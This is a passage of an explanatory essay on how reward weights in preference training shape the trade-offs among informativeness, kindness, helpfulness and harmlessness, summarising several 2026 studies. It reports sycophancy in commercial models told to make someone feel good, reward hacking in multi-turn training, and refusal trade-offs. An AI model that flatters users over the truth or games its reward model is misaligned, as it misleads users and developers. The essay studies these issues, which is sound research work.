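Here U_inf measures how well the phrase conveys the true rating, and U_soc measures how good a rating it leads the listener to expect. U_pre measures how well the phrase signals the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The formula has the same form as the ideal policy in RLHF, with α in place of 1/β and a reference model that gives every phrase equal probability. Murthy and colleagues inferred the weights ω from the choices, whereas RLHF produces choices from weights.

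They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each of two datasets, using either DPO or PPO, for eight combinations. The datasets were UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. As expected, UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on information in both models, and the Anthropic data generally led to a higher weight on kindness.

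The starting model had a more persistent effect. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did with either dataset and either algorithm, and the two didn't converge during training. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. This difference between the models fits the closed-form solution, in which the same reward can produce different behaviour from different reference models. But each run made only one pass through the data, and longer training might have narrowed the gap. Murthy and colleagues didn't vary any reward weight, so the experiment shows which other factors affect the balance but not how much a reward weight does.

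The inferred weights also depend on the units of each utility. An increase of one unit in U_inf means the listener is about 2.7 times as likely to infer the true rating, while one unit of U_soc is one extra star. If the scale ran to ten stars instead of five, the same choices would imply half as much weight on kindness relative to information. It is reasonable to compare Qwen with Llama on the same scale, but even if a developer published a training weight of 0.5, an inferred weight of 0.5 wouldn't show that the model matched it.

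Murthy and colleagues also instructed commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative, kind or both. The instructions shifted the inferred weights in the expected directions, and by more than the same goals shift people's weights. When told to make someone feel good, all three model families gave weight to appearing kind but little to the truth or to the listener's feelings, a pattern they associate with sycophancy. The pattern was stronger when the models were allowed a little reasoning. A business that writes its own system prompt can therefore change the balance after the developer has fixed every training weight.

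### Changing a known weight

To test whether a stated weight carries over to new settings, researchers would need to train models at several weights and then measure them on topics, languages or kinds of task that training didn't cover. Few published experiments seem to do this, and tests across languages or with tool use appear especially rare.

One small experiment includes conversations of several turns. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) trains SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, with six weightings of three rewards. The first is for answers that turn out to be more common than expected, the second is for accurate predictions of how common answers will be, and the third is for correct answers. The tests compare the model's answers with and without a statement that might sway it, and count how many turns it holds its position.

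All six weightings made the model hold its position for longer. The average gain was 0.79 turns with equal weights on the first two rewards and none on correctness, compared with 0.47 when only the first reward counted. On the test with added statements, however, using only the first reward raised the sycophancy score by 0.24 with the default prompt and lowered it by 0.24 with a prompt that described the reward. In the second case, the sycophancy score alone would mislead a developer, because the model gave the same answers with or without the statement and its accuracy fell by 0.25.

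A reward that ignored the model's answers reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full reward did, which suggests that the prompt had an effect of its own. The paper cannot explain this result, but it suggests that telling the model it will be rewarded for surprisingly common answers may discourage agreement. Each setting had only one run, so chance could explain some of the differences between weightings.

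*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) has more runs but doesn't test a weight at several strengths. It reports 40 GRPO runs, of which 20 emphasise a value, such as mentorship, and 20 suppress one. It measures sycophancy after 1,000 training steps, on a scale from 0 to 6. The neutral baseline scored 2.61. Nineteen of the 20 runs that emphasised a value scored above the baseline, and all 20 that suppressed one scored below it.

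The individual differences were mostly small, and 38 of the 40 confidence intervals overlapped the baseline's. The differences are more convincing together, because an unusually low baseline could make the emphasised runs look more sycophantic, but it would do the same to the suppressed runs. The experiment is good evidence that changing the emphasis on one quality can change another in a consistent direction. It doesn't show whether doubling the emphasis would double the effect.

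RAD's advantage over Safe RLHF on HarmBench is better evidence about new harmful requests, because Chittepu and colleagues hadn't used HarmBench even to choose checkpoints. But GPT-4o-mini compared the responses only on harmlessness, so the test can't show how the extra safety affected the balance with helpfulness on those requests.

Some papers offer only example responses as evidence. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 simply refuses a request for sexually explicit writing. With a weight of 0.5, it refuses the explicit content but offers to write a romantic scene. Many developers would want this difference, but one pair of answers doesn't show how often it occurs.

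Long conversations can change the outcome even when the trade-off weights stay fixed. Standard training rewards the next reply, which can favour replies that score well immediately but make the whole conversation worse. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) instead trains a model over several turns with a simulated user and averages the scores of its replies. The reward model's scores kept rising, while results on MindEval, a separate test, improved at first and then declined. The model learned some of the same tricks as in single-turn training, including asking several questions at once. The quality of its conversations depended on when training stopped, which readers couldn't tell from a published reward weight.

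### The cost of choosing one weighting

Even if a weight produced the intended balance everywhere, that balance might not suit everyone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default can't capture every preference of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that developers should, where feasible, leave preferences out of training and apply them afterwards.

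The argument works best for a classifier that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. If letting a harmful response through is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any response with a probability of harm above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the developer later decides the first error is only four times as bad, the threshold rises to 20% and the classifier stays the same.

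The alternative is to weight the two kinds of error differently in training. If learning is perfect, both methods lead to the same decisions. When learning takes resources, Gans argues, the weights also affect which differences between responses are worth learning, and the classifier may stop distinguishing cases that a later user cares about. His proof assumes that weighting reduces the value of learning finer distinctions. For one standard loss, this holds only if neither weight is above 1. Weights of 1 and 0.25 satisfy the condition, but weights of 4 and 1 don't, even though their ratio is the same, so the result depends on how the developer scales the loss.

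Gans treats RLHF separately, because it changes what a model writes rather than what it predicts. When β is low, training on one weighting concentrates the model on the answers that are best under that weighting. Anyone who prefers another weighting then loses options, which Gans calls a "capability tax".

For example, in the earlier comparison of reward formulas, full compliance scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, the safe partial answer scored 0.5 and 0.9, and refusal scored 0.1 and 1.0. A model trained with equal weights and a very low β almost always gives the partial answer. For someone who puts a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, that answer scores 0.58 and full compliance scores 0.76, so the tax is 0.18. For someone who puts 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on safety, the tax is zero because the partial answer is still the best of the three.

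Gans proves that the trained model does worse on average than a system that knows each user's weights and always selects the best possible answer. He states the result for a sufficiently small β, but under his assumptions it holds for any positive β, because the trained model sometimes gives a second-best answer. An untrained model that gives one answer would also do worse than that system, so the theorem doesn't show that training made anything worse.

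A fairer comparison selects from the same number of answers for each model. Suppose the untrained model gives each of the three answers a third of the time, and the trained model was trained with equal weights and β at 0.1. The table shows the average value to the user who puts a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, both for a single answer and for the best of four answers as scored by that user's weights.

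| Model | Single answer | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Trained with equal weights | 0.56 | 0.67 |

When the model gives only one answer, training on the wrong weights helps slightly because it makes refusals less common. When there are four answers to choose from, the untrained model does better because it fully complies more often. In this example, the tax appears only when the system can choose among several answers.

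Selection also works only if the model produces the right answer reasonably often. If the untrained model produces it 1% of the time, four attempts will include it about 4% of the time, and it takes around 300 attempts to have a 95% chance. Gans accepts that training a preference into the model can be better when sampling takes a lot of compute, and he proves that RLHF helps when the goal is stable and the reward is accurate.

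Selecting afterwards still requires a weight, such as the 0.8 in the example, and the scores it multiplies have the same problems of scale and error. The weight is easier to change, but it is still just as hard to interpret. Developers may also want to remove some options permanently. If a model can still write bomb recipes and only a selector blocks them, a mistake in the selector's weights could let them through.

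Training can also preserve variety deliberately. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) trains a model on the helpfulness of the most helpful of four answers and the harmlessness of the most harmless, with a weight on each. Of the earlier replies, A complies and scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, while B refuses and scores −1 and 2. Under equal weights, a policy that always gives the same reply gets 0.5, whichever reply it is. A policy that mixes them evenly gets 2.25, because four attempts usually include both. In the paper's experiment, Alpaca-7B learned to produce varied answers that covered different trade-offs, which made later selection more effective. Without a selector, though, the even mixture of A and B would comply with the risky request half the time.

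The experiment also varies the helpfulness weight while holding the KL divergence from the starting model near 0.1, instead of fixing β. With β fixed, a new weight could change the divergence as well as the balance, which would make the weight's effect harder to isolate.

### Are weights still worth setting?

A weight is useful because a developer can change it by a known amount and repeat the run. If the reward models, training prompts, algorithm and starting model stay the same, two runs at different weights form a controlled experiment. OpenAI could have trained the April version of GPT-4o again with the thumbs signal at zero and at half its weight, then compared how sycophantic the resulting models were. That would have helped to separate the signal's effect from the effects of memory and fresher data. Developers can also shift a balance by revising the instructions to labellers, but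 halving the strength of an instruction is harder.

The case against weights is that they appear to state each goal's importance but may reveal little about its influence on training. For example, *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives equal weights to harmlessness, helpfulness and conciseness in one experiment. The harmlessness score comes from a classifier of toxic language, and it was already 0.999 out of 1 before training. The weight on harmlessness could still discourage the model from becoming toxic, but it could hardly make the model safer, and the paper notes that the classifier doesn't detect polite help with a dangerous request. The helpfulness score is just a word count, capped at 120. The equal weights alone would give a reader the wrong idea of what training encouraged.

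This objection rules out using a weight as a public description of a model's priorities. It is weaker against using it as an internal control, because a developer who measures the result at each setting doesn't need the number to mean anything by itself. The developer must repeat the measurements when the rewards, starting model, system prompt or mix of training prompts changes, because the same weight may then have a different effect.

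Tests also need to cover qualities that were not given a weight. In the 40 runs that emphasised or suppressed a value, sycophancy changed as a side effect, and a developer who tested only the targeted values would have missed the change. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, but its release process had no test for it.
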